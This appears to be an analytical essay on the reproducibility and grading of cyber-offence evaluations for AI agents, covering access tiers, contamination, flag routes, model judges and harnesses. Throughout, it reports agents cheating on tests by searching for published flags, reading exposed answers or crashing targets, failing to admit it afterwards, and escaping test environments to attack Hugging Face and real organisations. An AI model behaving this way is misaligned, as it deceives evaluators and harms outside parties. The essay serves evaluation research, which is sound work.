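OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, shows how much the details matter. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave users GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level filters, while Daybreak Red gave them a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for checking exploits and more advanced research. On a set of requests about advanced security work, the models responded at these rates:

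- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber: 95%

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, presumably because the model still refused them. A paper that mentions only "trusted access" therefore leaves out essential information, and should name the tier as well as the model.

Heldt and colleagues tested systems with both ordinary access and Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Sol and the system they list as "Daybreak Blue alias" both had an average attack score of 0.13, while Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 0.60. It is unclear from these averages whether the OpenAI systems were held back by refusals or a lack of skill.

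Restrictions can differ between ordinary accounts. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so two researchers could send the same tasks to the same model and get different scores. A researcher who gets a low score should check the traces for refusals before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

AISI often avoids this problem by having the safeguards disabled. It says it does this to assess a model's maximum capability, and that this is common practice in testing advanced models. The choice is sensible for a government that wants to know how much damage a model could do if someone got around its protections, but such tests don't measure what an ordinary user can do with the released product. For Zero Energy, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, and OpenAI later released the model with tighter safeguards.

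Tests without safeguards also need careful containment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security task that AISI ran 122 times with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Centers (2026) reported in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that some of Irregular's test networks were connected to the real internet in summer 2026. Zero Energy had no internet access.

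### The contamination argument

Many owners keep their tasks private to avoid contamination. A model that has seen a published solution, in training or in its search results, can pass without the skill being tested, so a public test may become a less useful measure of how models handle new problems. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives this reason for keeping its environments private and sharing only aggregate findings.

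A private task may still not be new to the model. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen a solution in training even if none is public. Anyone who tests a model on a developer's servers also has to send the task there. Private material can leak, too. According to the same paper, OpenAI agents that attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

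Owners can reply that privacy lowers the risk without removing it, and that they can replace a task after a leak. This is a good defence of secrecy for tasks still in use, but it is less persuasive for a test that the best models already pass. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a perfect score on Zero Energy, so contamination could not raise it. AISI may still want to keep that range private so it can test weaker models, as it did when it used The Last Ones to measure how far open-weight models trail. Once those models also pass, contamination is no longer much of a reason to withhold the range.

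Public tasks can also be partly protected. Lee and Brumley change the memory layout each time the ExploitBench grader runs a submission, so an exploit that uses a memorised address should fail. In the main condition, 429 submissions used fixed addresses and none earned credit by doing so. The grader cannot stop a model from remembering a general technique, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation altogether.

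### The misuse argument

Some owners withhold material because it could help real attackers. This argument has three premises: exploits and traces contain methods that work outside the test, some readers could use these methods but could not have developed them alone, and the likely harm outweighs the benefit of letting other researchers check the result. Heldt and colleagues withhold exploit instructions and traces, citing the risk of misuse.

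Critics can object that much of this information is already public and that defenders need it too. The ExploitBench vulnerabilities all had fixes before the study, and Lee and Brumley argue that the same tests can help security teams decide which flaws to repair first. The strength of the misuse argument depends on the material. A container with an old, fixed flaw gives an attacker little help. A trace from Zero Energy might give more, because AISI reports that the models developed new techniques and built their own tools. An owner could reasonably publish the container but withhold the trace.

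The case for keeping model weights private also rests on the premise that a release is irreversible. AISI points out that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and keep copies that nobody can monitor or withdraw. One objection is that other open-weight models will reach the same level within months, but AISI replies that defenders can use those months to prepare. Even if AISI is right, this justifies keeping the weights private but not refusing all outside tests, because a developer can let vetted researchers run a model on its own servers without giving them a copy.

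### Flaws that have no fix

The case for secrecy is strongest when a task contains an undisclosed flaw in real software. Publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers before the vendor could fix it and users could protect themselves. Heldt and colleagues are withholding their material while fixes are being prepared. Irregular has also told the affected vendors about flaws that models discovered during FrontierCyber runs.

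This reason holds only until the vendor has released a fix and users have had time to install it, and only for the real flaws. The constructed protocol in the study by Heldt and colleagues is not a privately disclosed flaw in someone's product, so withholding it would require another reason, such as preventing contamination.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the choice of tasks. Heldt and colleagues chose software in their own areas of expertise and say that their sample is not random, but readers cannot assess how unusual the selection is because the names are hidden. Authors could partly remedy this by publishing a hash of each private file with the paper, along with a date for reviewing the restriction. Readers could then use the hashes to confirm that any files released later were the originals.

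### Commercial interest

Good security tests are expensive to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and FrontierCyber needs racks of physical devices that Irregular can reset between runs. Irregular says it keeps its tests private because of contamination and their diagnostic value, but a company that sells tests also has a commercial reason not to give them away, particularly if customers value them because models have not seen them.

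The objection is that the same commercial incentive could discourage a company from publicising faults in its product. Public funding would weaken the commercial reason for secrecy, and a government test could in principle be made public once the other reasons no longer applied. That might be harder when a contractor has built part of the test.

But selling a test can widen access. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made ranges hosted by the company, and quotes AISI thanking SpecterOps for helping to design and build the ranges in AISI's research. Two customers who bought the same range could compare their results even though the public could not see the tasks, provided that the range stayed the same between purchases and they had permission to publish.

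### Faults that outsiders cannot find

Private tests can contain mistakes that outsiders have little chance of finding. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so the models could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 summarises AISI's view that the models in effect started with a foothold in the network but no credentials.

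AISI published this fault itself, which supports the reply that a careful owner can be trusted to look for problems and report them. But the fault remained even though outside experts had helped build and review the design, and nobody outside AISI can correct the router and run the models again. It is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved all 12 runs without the fault. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

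Heldt and colleagues also tested their own graders for faults. For one task, they ran 41 checks on different versions of the program, including a deliberately broken one. Seven of the checks passed the broken version, although a separate check rejected it. Such tests are valuable because a repair that disables a program can look secure. But this test covered only one selected task, and outsiders cannot extend it to the others without access.

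Faults in public tests, such as XBOW's broken containers and the mislabelled scripts that Chen found, give a rough idea of what owners can miss. There is no reason to think private tests have fewer such faults. The owner of a private test may have more time and money for maintenance, but fewer people who can notice a mistake.

### Substitutes for public repetition

An owner that cannot release a test or a model can invite an outside evaluator. For example, the evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with access to OpenAI's internal records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

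OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited METR's team back, first to clarify how OpenAI had put the data together and later to provide a more complete set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents during training. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can use this statement to gauge how much the redactions mattered without seeing the missing text.

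Developers have since made longer-term arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If a delay lasted until after a model's release, the findings could no longer affect the decision to release it.

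An evaluator who reruns a private test on a private model can reproduce the result in the ACM's sense. Reading the developer's records is a weaker check, because any mistake in the original set-up remains in the records. In either case, everyone else has to trust the evaluator, which they can do with more confidence if several evaluators have access and can choose what to examine.

Owners can also release part of a test. Irregular has published the methodology of one private test set and promised full details of one example task from another. An example helps readers understand the tests, but an owner is likely to choose one that works well. Readers would learn more if an outside evaluator picked a few tasks at random after the runs and published them with their graders and traces. The random sample would give a fairer idea of the quality of the rest, and the owner would lose only the published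 tasks.

Some outputs can be checked without the model that produced them. In November 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a type of encryption that should resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Anyone with the proof files can repeat the check. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and judge the results' practical importance.

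The same approach could work for some security tests. If Anthropic allowed Lee and Brumley to publish Mythos Preview's 18 successful exploits, other teams could run them through the public ExploitBench grader to check whether they work. The finished exploits alone would not show how often the model fails, whether it had help, or whether it stayed within 300 turns. Teams would need the full traces to check those details, and the model itself to measure the success rate again.

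## Whether a correct answer shows the intended skill

Checking a flag or rerunning an exploit confirms that the answer is right but doesn't show how the agent got it. On many tasks, the intended attack is only one of several possible routes.

### Routes to a correct flag

An agent can arrive at a correct flag in at least five ways:

- **Intended attack.** The agent exploits the weakness that the task's author had in mind and obtains the flag from the target.
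- **Derivation.** The agent works out the flag by reasoning, for example by decoding a short message in its head, without running an attack.
- **Exposed answer.** The agent simply reads the flag somewhere in the test environment.
- **Recall.** The model remembers the flag or the solution from its training data.
- **Outside lookup.** The agent finds a published flag or solution online during the attempt.

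Recall depends on contamination before the test, while a lookup happens during it. Some authors use one term for both. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, define "solution contamination" as any access to information that improperly reveals the solution. They distinguish this from "grader gaming", in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The grader counted this as a success in at least 4.8% of the logs.

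Some of these ways of reaching a correct answer take skill. A tester may accept a derivation when measuring whether a model can solve cryptography puzzles, but should not accept one when measuring whether it can attack a running server.

### Reused tasks and live competitions

If models benefit from remembering old tasks, they should do worse on new ones. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested this by entering agents in live CTF competitions, before anyone had published solutions.

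CTFusion enters several agents in a live competition through one account, because separate accounts would fill the public scoreboard with artificial teams. If the agents used that account directly, a task that one agent had solved would appear as solved to all the others. CTFusion therefore places a program between the agents and the competition. The program keeps a separate record for each agent, forwards only the first correct flag for each task, and checks later submissions itself.

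The researchers took part in five competitions in July and August 2025, using three models and two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. They also ran the same agents on 180 NYU CTF Bench tasks from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Each agent had up to three attempts per task, at about $3 per attempt.

| Model | Harness | Live tasks solved | NYU tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
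| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |

On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the reused tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations did at least twice as well on the reused tasks. However, the live scores are based on few solved tasks. The percentages imply that there were 176 live tasks, and that the best combination solved 17 and three others solved nine each.

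Difficulty could explain part of the gap. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, past results and a community vote. The mean weight was 31.6 for the NYU events and 39.6 for the live ones, so the live competitions were somewhat harder by this rough measure. But the live events' weights varied widely. UIUCTF had a weight of 69 and SekaiCTF 55, while the other three were close to 25, below the NYU mean.

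Five of the six combinations earned no rank at SekaiCTF, a hard event, which suggests that they solved none of its 37 tasks. Without SekaiCTF, the live average would rise to at most 7.8%, about half the NYU figure, so that event alone doesn't account for the gap. However, an event's weight is only a rough guide to the difficulty of its individual tasks. Lee and colleagues say that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination and call their analysis suggestive.

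A stronger test would match old and new tasks by the share of human teams that solved them. Another would run the same tasks on two similar models, one trained before the competition and one trained after the solutions appeared.

The researchers also tried to measure recall directly by telling D-CIPHER not to use any earlier knowledge of the task and to rely on its own reasoning. The number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute much of the original success to contamination, but the evidence is weak. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if the results are independent, so it could be chance. The instruction might also have discouraged the models from using legitimate security knowledge, and a model may not be able to tell a remembered solution from general expertise.

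When the researchers gave D-CIPHER a search tool and told it to begin each task with a search, its average score on the NYU tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or from 68 to 130 solutions over three models and 180 tasks. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. Cheating could therefore account for the whole increase of 62 solutions, although the agent might have solved some of those tasks without it.

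In one case, the agent downloaded the benchmark's software package and printed the flag from it. Keeping the flags out of the model's prompt does not prevent this if the agent can download the public task records.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

Comparing scores on old and new tasks gives only indirect evidence about how an agent solved a particular task. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence in the traces. They ran six models on 240 tasks from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, CTFTiny (a smaller test set) and a set of Hack The Box puzzles. The 1,435 attempts all used D-CIPHER, with a limit of $3 each.

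Their auditing system, CTF-ABACUS, works through each trace in four steps:

1. D-CIPHER uses one agent to plan and others to carry out the plan, so the system first puts all their actions in time order and pairs each with what the agent observed.
2. A model labels each action with a phase, such as gathering information or exploitation, and a technique from standard security catalogues.
3. A program finds where the flag first appears and when the agent submits it. A model identifies the first action that actually exploits the target, if there is one.
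4. Fixed rules assign a route. A flag from the target counts as an executed attack if an exploit came before it, and otherwise as exposed. A flag from an external source is a lookup. If a flag appears only in the agent's reasoning, a person decides where it came from.

The researchers excluded 47 attempts that they could not evaluate. The agents recovered the flag in 1,056 of the others:

| Route | Flags | Share |
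|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derivation | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed answer | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recall | 9 | 0.9% |
| Outside lookup | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked from the run, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The counts for executed attacks and lookups were calculated from the published totals. Milner and colleagues call everything below derivation in the table unsupported, 16.2% in all. There were 151 cases of exposed answers and 17 of recall and lookup combined, even though many of these tasks had been public for years.

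Contamination may have affected more than the nine cases of recall, which are only those in which the flag itself came from memory. If a model remembers a published method and carries it out, CTF-ABACUS counts an executed attack because an exploit precedes the flag. CTFusion's comparison of old and new tasks would detect both remembered flags and remembered methods, but it cannot separate their effect from differences in difficulty.

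The figure for exposed answers is also uncertain because the intended solution to a very easy task may be little more than reading a file. The researchers acknowledge that an exploit can look like a shortcut on such tasks, and that even a human reviewer cannot always tell them apart.

Whether a task tests the intended skill depends partly on which agent attempts it, so removing the faulty tasks would not solve the problem. Agents recovered at least one flag on 196 tasks, but only five of these exposed the answer to all six models. On 40.3% of the 196, some successes came from an executed attack and others did not.

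Broken targets can also lead an agent to get the flag some other way. In one InterCode-CTF attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine. It described the task as well known and produced the flag from its own reasoning. In a Cybench attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target and instead found the organisers' published solution, which included the flag. A grader that checks only the flag would mark both attempts as successful, although neither model reached its target.

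There seems to be no quick way to find such cases. The researchers tried a simple keyword detector on the command that produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of executed attacks and 29.0% of unsupported flags, so it could hardly tell the two apart. The same command can be part of a proper analysis or simply reveal an exposed answer, depending on what came before it. This also matters for training trajectories that developers select by checking only the flag.

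### When agents can search the web

Lookups were rare in that study, but they become common when the harness includes search tools. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search and ran them on the 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 attempts, 78 of which (37.1%) involved cheating. Counting failed attempts as well, 167 attempts involved cheating, and 161 of those involved a web search.

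Other audits of Cybench give much lower rates than the 37.1% that Kouremetis and colleagues report. Hamin and Edelman report cheating in 0.3% of logs, which CAISI traces to three tasks for GPT-5 and one for o3. Meerkat, an audit that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4%. Part of the difference arises because Kouremetis and colleagues count a search as cheating if the query names the task or competition, even if the agent found nothing useful. Their figure therefore does not estimate how many passes depended on a lookup.

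The same study shows that an agent may cheat on a task it can solve legitimately. With no instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only eight of those passes were clean. After the researchers told it to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for solutions, it passed 20, all cleanly. Counting only the clean passes from the first run would have greatly understated the model's ability. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again.

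The results for all models were:

| Instruction | Clean passes | Passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 78 |
| Standard: solve the task legitimately | 174 | 30 |
| Severe: a list of prohibited actions and a threat of failure | 174 | 11 |

One model's results under the standard instruction are missing because it ended most of its attempts without doing anything. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction. The researchers estimate that a model's score could vary by chance by about four tasks out of 23, so the totals are more reliable than most individual comparisons.

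The instructions took almost no effort to add, but they did not affect all forms of cheating equally. Between the first condition and the last, the number of attempts with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which the agent looked for the answer in its own test environment rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Seven models first did this under the severe instruction. Instructions therefore do not replace the need to remove exposed answers from the environment.

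### What happens to the rankings

Cheating can change how models rank if it raises some scores by a larger proportion than others. Milner and colleagues rescored their six models to count only executed attacks. Every score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, a fairly narrow range, but the order of the models still changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order.

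The paper does not say which coefficient this is. If it is Spearman's, the usual formula without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moves. With six models, a correlation of 0.60 means the squares of these moves add up to 14. This would happen if the first model dropped to fourth, the fourth rose to second and the second rose to first, with the others staying where they were.

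This change in order does not show that some models cheat much more than others. The choice of model explained only 0.2% of the variation in the corrections, less than the researchers would expect by chance, while the choice of test set explained 3.7%. The order probably changed because the models' scores were close together. If so, a second set of runs could also reorder them. On individual test sets, the correlation ranged from −0.06 on the Hack The Box tasks to 0.88 on Cybench.

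CTFusion, by contrast, ranked three models in the same order on old and live tasks: GPT-4.1, then Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is only weak evidence that contamination leaves rankings unchanged, because two random orderings of three models agree one time in six.

The stricter scores exclude derivations, even though human reviewers had accepted them as valid reasoning. Derivations make up 115 of the 286 flags without an executed attack. A tester interested in reasoning as well as attacks should report them separately instead of counting them as failures. The average correction was largest on InterCode-CTF, at 29.8%, compared with 11.4% on CTFTiny.

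### The limits of model judges

All these counts depend partly on models that read traces, because there are too many for people to read in full. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If 0.3% of logs contain cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 random logs has a 74% chance of finding none.

Milner and colleagues ran the audit with two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw only actions and observations when labelling steps, so that neither would favour models from its own family. Most of the published figures use Claude's labels. Security researchers then reviewed 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts, and agreed with those verdicts on 93.5% of the executed attacks and 86.7% of the exposed answers.

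The second figure is less certain because, if the 92 cases had the same mix as the full set, only about 15 of them were exposed answers. The errors would still not overturn the main result. If every disagreement was the system's mistake and the case belonged in the other of these two categories, the share of executed attacks would fall from 72.9% to about 70%.

Kouremetis and colleagues inspected several hundred traces by hand and found that their model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed more cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages. They added a program that searches for suspicious patterns, asked the judge to reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and sent the unresolved cases to a person. The program alone would have raised many false alarms, since a command that reads a flag can be a legitimate part of an exploit.

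Evaluators need an independent judge to determine whether an agent cheated, even if they also ask the agent. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model in its analysis attempted to cheat on cyber tasks at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted it too. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but it describes its automated counts as lower bounds.

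### A judge or a fixed check

ExploitGym's second grading stage, an agent judge, lowers scores substantially. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but the judge accepted only 157 as uses of the intended vulnerability. GPT-5.5 captured 210, and the judge accepted 120. If only flags counted, the gap between the two models would have been 16 tasks instead of 37.

According to Wang and colleagues, the agents in the rejected attempts often found a different flaw that was easier to exploit, so most of these attempts do not seem to have been cheating in the usual sense. Finding an easier flaw is an important skill, but the task was meant to test whether an agent can exploit one particular flaw. The researchers were right to publish both numbers.

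To test their judges, two authors labelled 58 successful attempts themselves, 30 of which used the intended flaw. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched all 58 labels. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56 and wrongly accepted two exploits that used an unrelated flaw. The two judges agreed on 93.9% of the 313 attempts in the main experiments, and people settled the rest.

Anthropic's experiments are an exception. They used only the Claude judge, which made the two lenient mistakes, so the Mythos Preview result depends on that judge. The effect is probably small. If the judge accepts 2 of every 28 exploits that it should reject, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. If the error rate were 23%, the upper end of its 95% Wilson interval, about 20 would be wrong, and Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5.

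ExploitBench grades 16 capabilities, checking each with a program rather than a model judge. Lee and Brumley argue that model judges introduce bias and inaccuracy that depend on the model, and that a grader must be able to distinguish a real capability from one the agent merely describes. To confirm that a submission triggers the flaw, for example, the grader compares the vulnerable and fixed versions of the software, as CyberGym's does. For many of the later steps, it sets a new random challenge each time. The agent can submit any number of times but learns only which checks it passed.

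Anyone can repeat these checks without access to a particular judge model, and a persuasive trace cannot influence them. But passing a random challenge does not by itself show which flaw the agent used or where it learned the method. ExploitGym's judge can look for both in the trace. Fixed checks also take a lot of work to build, and ExploitBench covers far fewer vulnerabilities than ExploitGym, all of them in one program. The two methods would work well together, with fixed checks to establish what the exploit does and a trace review to establish how the agent found it.

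### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking ExploitGym as an internal test went outside the test environment to look for solutions, including on Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the agents involved already had a correct flag through cheating, but kept looking because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's internal version checked only the flag, so it would have accepted the flags they already had. Scores from those runs are therefore not evidence of skill in exploitation unless someone has reviewed the traces.

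### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on the route to the answer. New tasks protect against recall and lookup, at least until solutions appear, and private tasks can extend that protection. They do nothing about exposed answers, which were by far the most common unsupported route in the study by Milner and colleagues. Live competitions also make results harder to repeat. A competition lasts only a few days, and Lee and colleagues could not run their agents often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Another team can run the tasks later if the organisers release them, but by then solutions will be available.

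Randomising identifiers takes less work. A new flag for each run, as in ExploitGym, would have blocked the direct copying in most of the 71 cheating cases in CTFusion, although the agents might have followed the published solutions instead. Changing the names of tasks and competitions would make those solutions harder to find, but an agent could still identify the task from a distinctive file or puzzle. A new flag also does not help if the agent can read it in the test environment.

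A canary string is a unique piece of text that authors put in their task files so that AI developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen at least one of the files. The method relies on developers to filter their data, and it misses solutions that other people publish without the string. It also cannot stop a model from looking up a solution or finding an exposed answer during the test. Canary strings are worth including because they take little effort to add, but they do not prove that a task is clean.

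Blocking internet access stops lookups more directly, if the block works. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes CTF tests that Irregular accidentally connected to the internet, although the instructions said the models were offline. Testers should therefore check the connection themselves and search the traces for outside traffic. A block also prevents models from researching techniques on the web, as human competitors normally do. A tester who wants to measure that skill could provide a fixed collection of reference material without solutions.

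Stricter grading can deal with all the unsupported routes, but only if the trace contains enough evidence. It is also the only one of these remedies that testers can apply to old results, if they kept the traces.

Tasks with no solution offer another check, since any success on one must come from a shortcut or a faulty grader. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, which uses such tasks for programming. However, impossible tasks can also encourage cheating. When AISI accidentally made a task impossible, the model persisted to the point of trying to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the July incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Security testers should therefore use impossible tasks only in a well-isolated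 environment and give the agent a clear way to stop.

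## Shared harnesses and the effect of the harness on scores

An agent's score depends on the harness as well as the model, even when the agent solves a task by the intended route. Researchers who want to compare models therefore often run them all in the same harness.

### What a shared harness holds fixed

Lee and Brumley call their common harness for ExploitBench the uniform runner. It keeps five things the same for every model:

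- the prompt, which changes between tasks only in the details of the vulnerability and includes an instruction not to give up
- the tools, including one that runs a command and one that submits an exploit to the grader
- the handling of context, which here means no trimming or summarising of earlier steps, although the model sees at most 2,000 characters of output from any command
- the budget of 300 turns, with one minute for each command
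- the stopping rule, which ends an attempt early once the agent has run code of its choice

Lee and Brumley write that differences between models in this condition are "directly attributable to the model, not the harness". This is only partly true, because a shared harness can suit some models better than others. For example, a model trained to work with summarised histories may do worse in a harness that keeps the full history as it grows.

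The same problem affects settings that a harness applies to every model. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) kept the D-CIPHER harness fixed and varied the model settings on the 50 tasks in CTFTiny. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks at a temperature of 1.0, and GPT-4.1 at 0.6. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with a response limit of 4,096 tokens, but 10 with a limit of 8,192.

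Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 solved only one more task at its best temperature than at the default. Claude did best at the harness's default temperature, response length and top-p, with the same score of 38 in each comparison, so the three peaks appear to come from a single baseline result, which may have been lucky. The halving of GPT-4.1's score is less likely to be due to chance, and it suggests that one shared limit can hold back a particular model.

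### Inspect and CAIBench

Many teams use an existing framework instead of writing their own harness. One is Inspect, which is open source and developed by the UK AI Security Institute with Meridian Labs. According to the *Inspect* guide, an evaluation combines a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces an answer and a scorer that grades it. In the guide's CTF example, the solver is a built-in agent with a command line and a to-do list. The agent works inside a container and can submit up to three answers, and the scorer passes an answer that contains the flag.

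Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and works with more than 20 model providers. AISI reports growing adoption in AI safety. AISI also released plugins for isolating agents because existing tools had important limitations. For example, some could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or files.

Two teams can both use Inspect and still have different harnesses, because users can change the prompt, tools and number of attempts, or replace the built-in agent with Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. A paper therefore needs to report these choices as well as the framework's name.

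Scores can also depend on the harness version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) describes a release on 31 October that stopped certain outside agents from ending the whole attempt when they reached their own limit. Now only that agent's part ends. The release also fixed an error that made Claude models fail if Inspect did not recognise them and the agent's tools changed during a run. A fault in a shared harness can therefore lower the scores of only one developer's models.

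Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combine existing and new tests in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. They count more than 10,000 items, but nearly all are multiple-choice questions and only about 140 are hands-on tasks. They work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that also makes the harness, CAI, and two of the tested models, alias0 and alias1.

The hands-on tasks run in containers. Each model gets one attempt, with up to 100 interactions on a CTF task and 200 on a cyber range. With CAI as the common harness, the models solved these shares of the Cybench tasks:

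- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 46%
- alias1: 31%
- GPT-5: 28%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 18%
- alias0: 14%
- Qwen3-32B: 10%

The paper reports 38 Cybench tasks in one place and 35 in another, and the original set has 40, so these percentages may not be comparable with other published Cybench scores.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also report that a good match between model and harness can improve results by up to 2.6 times. Their evidence comes from contests in which two agent systems attack each other's machines and defend their own. CAI with alias1 played against four rivals, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with a version of GPT-5. The model and the harness changed together in every match, so the result cannot show how much either contributed. Separating their effects would require running the same model in several harnesses.

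The figure of 2.6 also favors the company's own system because it compares the best scores of CAI with alias1 over four matches to each rival's score in its only match. On average, CAI with alias1 won 69.6% of the points in its matches, about 1.6 times the 42.6% for the next best systems. The matches used only two of the benchmark's ten machines, both from the easiest level. Alias1 and GPT-5 had earlier competed on all ten machines, both using CAI as the harness, and alias1 won only on those same two. GPT-5 won on four, and the other four were ties.

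### ExploitBench's three conditions

Lee and Brumley separated the two effects better by keeping the model and changing the harness. They ran all nine models in the uniform runner, and then again with coaching, which means that the runner sends the model a message at certain points:

- after 50 turns without a submission, it asks the model to submit whatever it has
- after 75% of the turns, it gives the number remaining and asks the model to concentrate on the highest level it can still reach
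- if the model stops before using its budget, it asks the model to continue

The third condition replaced the runner with the vendor's own tool, but only for GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Counting the best of three runs on each of the 41 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 had these results:

| GPT-5.5 | Uniform runner | Coaching | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 27 | 32 | 31 |
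| Partial control inside V8's sandbox | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| Access to memory outside the sandbox | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ran code of its choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean cost per attempt | $51 | $67 | $10 |

Lee and Brumley call partial control inside the sandbox the engine-primitive level, because the agent has built basic operations that an exploit can reuse, such as reading and writing some of the engine's memory. Both alternatives to the uniform runner helped GPT-5.5 reach this level much more often, but neither helped it get past the sandbox more often.

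The one case of code execution, in 123 runs, is weak evidence that Codex CLI increases what GPT-5.5 can achieve. The model had already reached every level but the last on the same vulnerability in the uniform runner. The evidence is clearer that Codex CLI saves money, about four-fifths of the cost. Lee and Brumley attribute the better results to the tool's prompts and context management, and note that it also tends to stop before using up its turns.

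Coaching had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose count at the engine-primitive level fell from 16 to 8. Lee and Brumley conclude that developers cannot swap one model for another and leave the coaching unchanged. But requests to the model's provider also failed about three times as often, which ended attempts early. Two other figures suggest that these interruptions explain much of the drop. Gemini's mean cost per attempt fell from $28 to $20, while coaching made every other model more expensive. Gemini also reached the faulty code on only 29 vulnerabilities, down from 40, even though the prompt includes the fix, which shows where that code is.

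The effect on the other models was small. At the engine-primitive level, Kimi K2.6 went from zero vulnerabilities to three, Opus 4.7 stayed at 12, and Mythos Preview rose from 35 to 37. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 vulnerabilities, down from 18.

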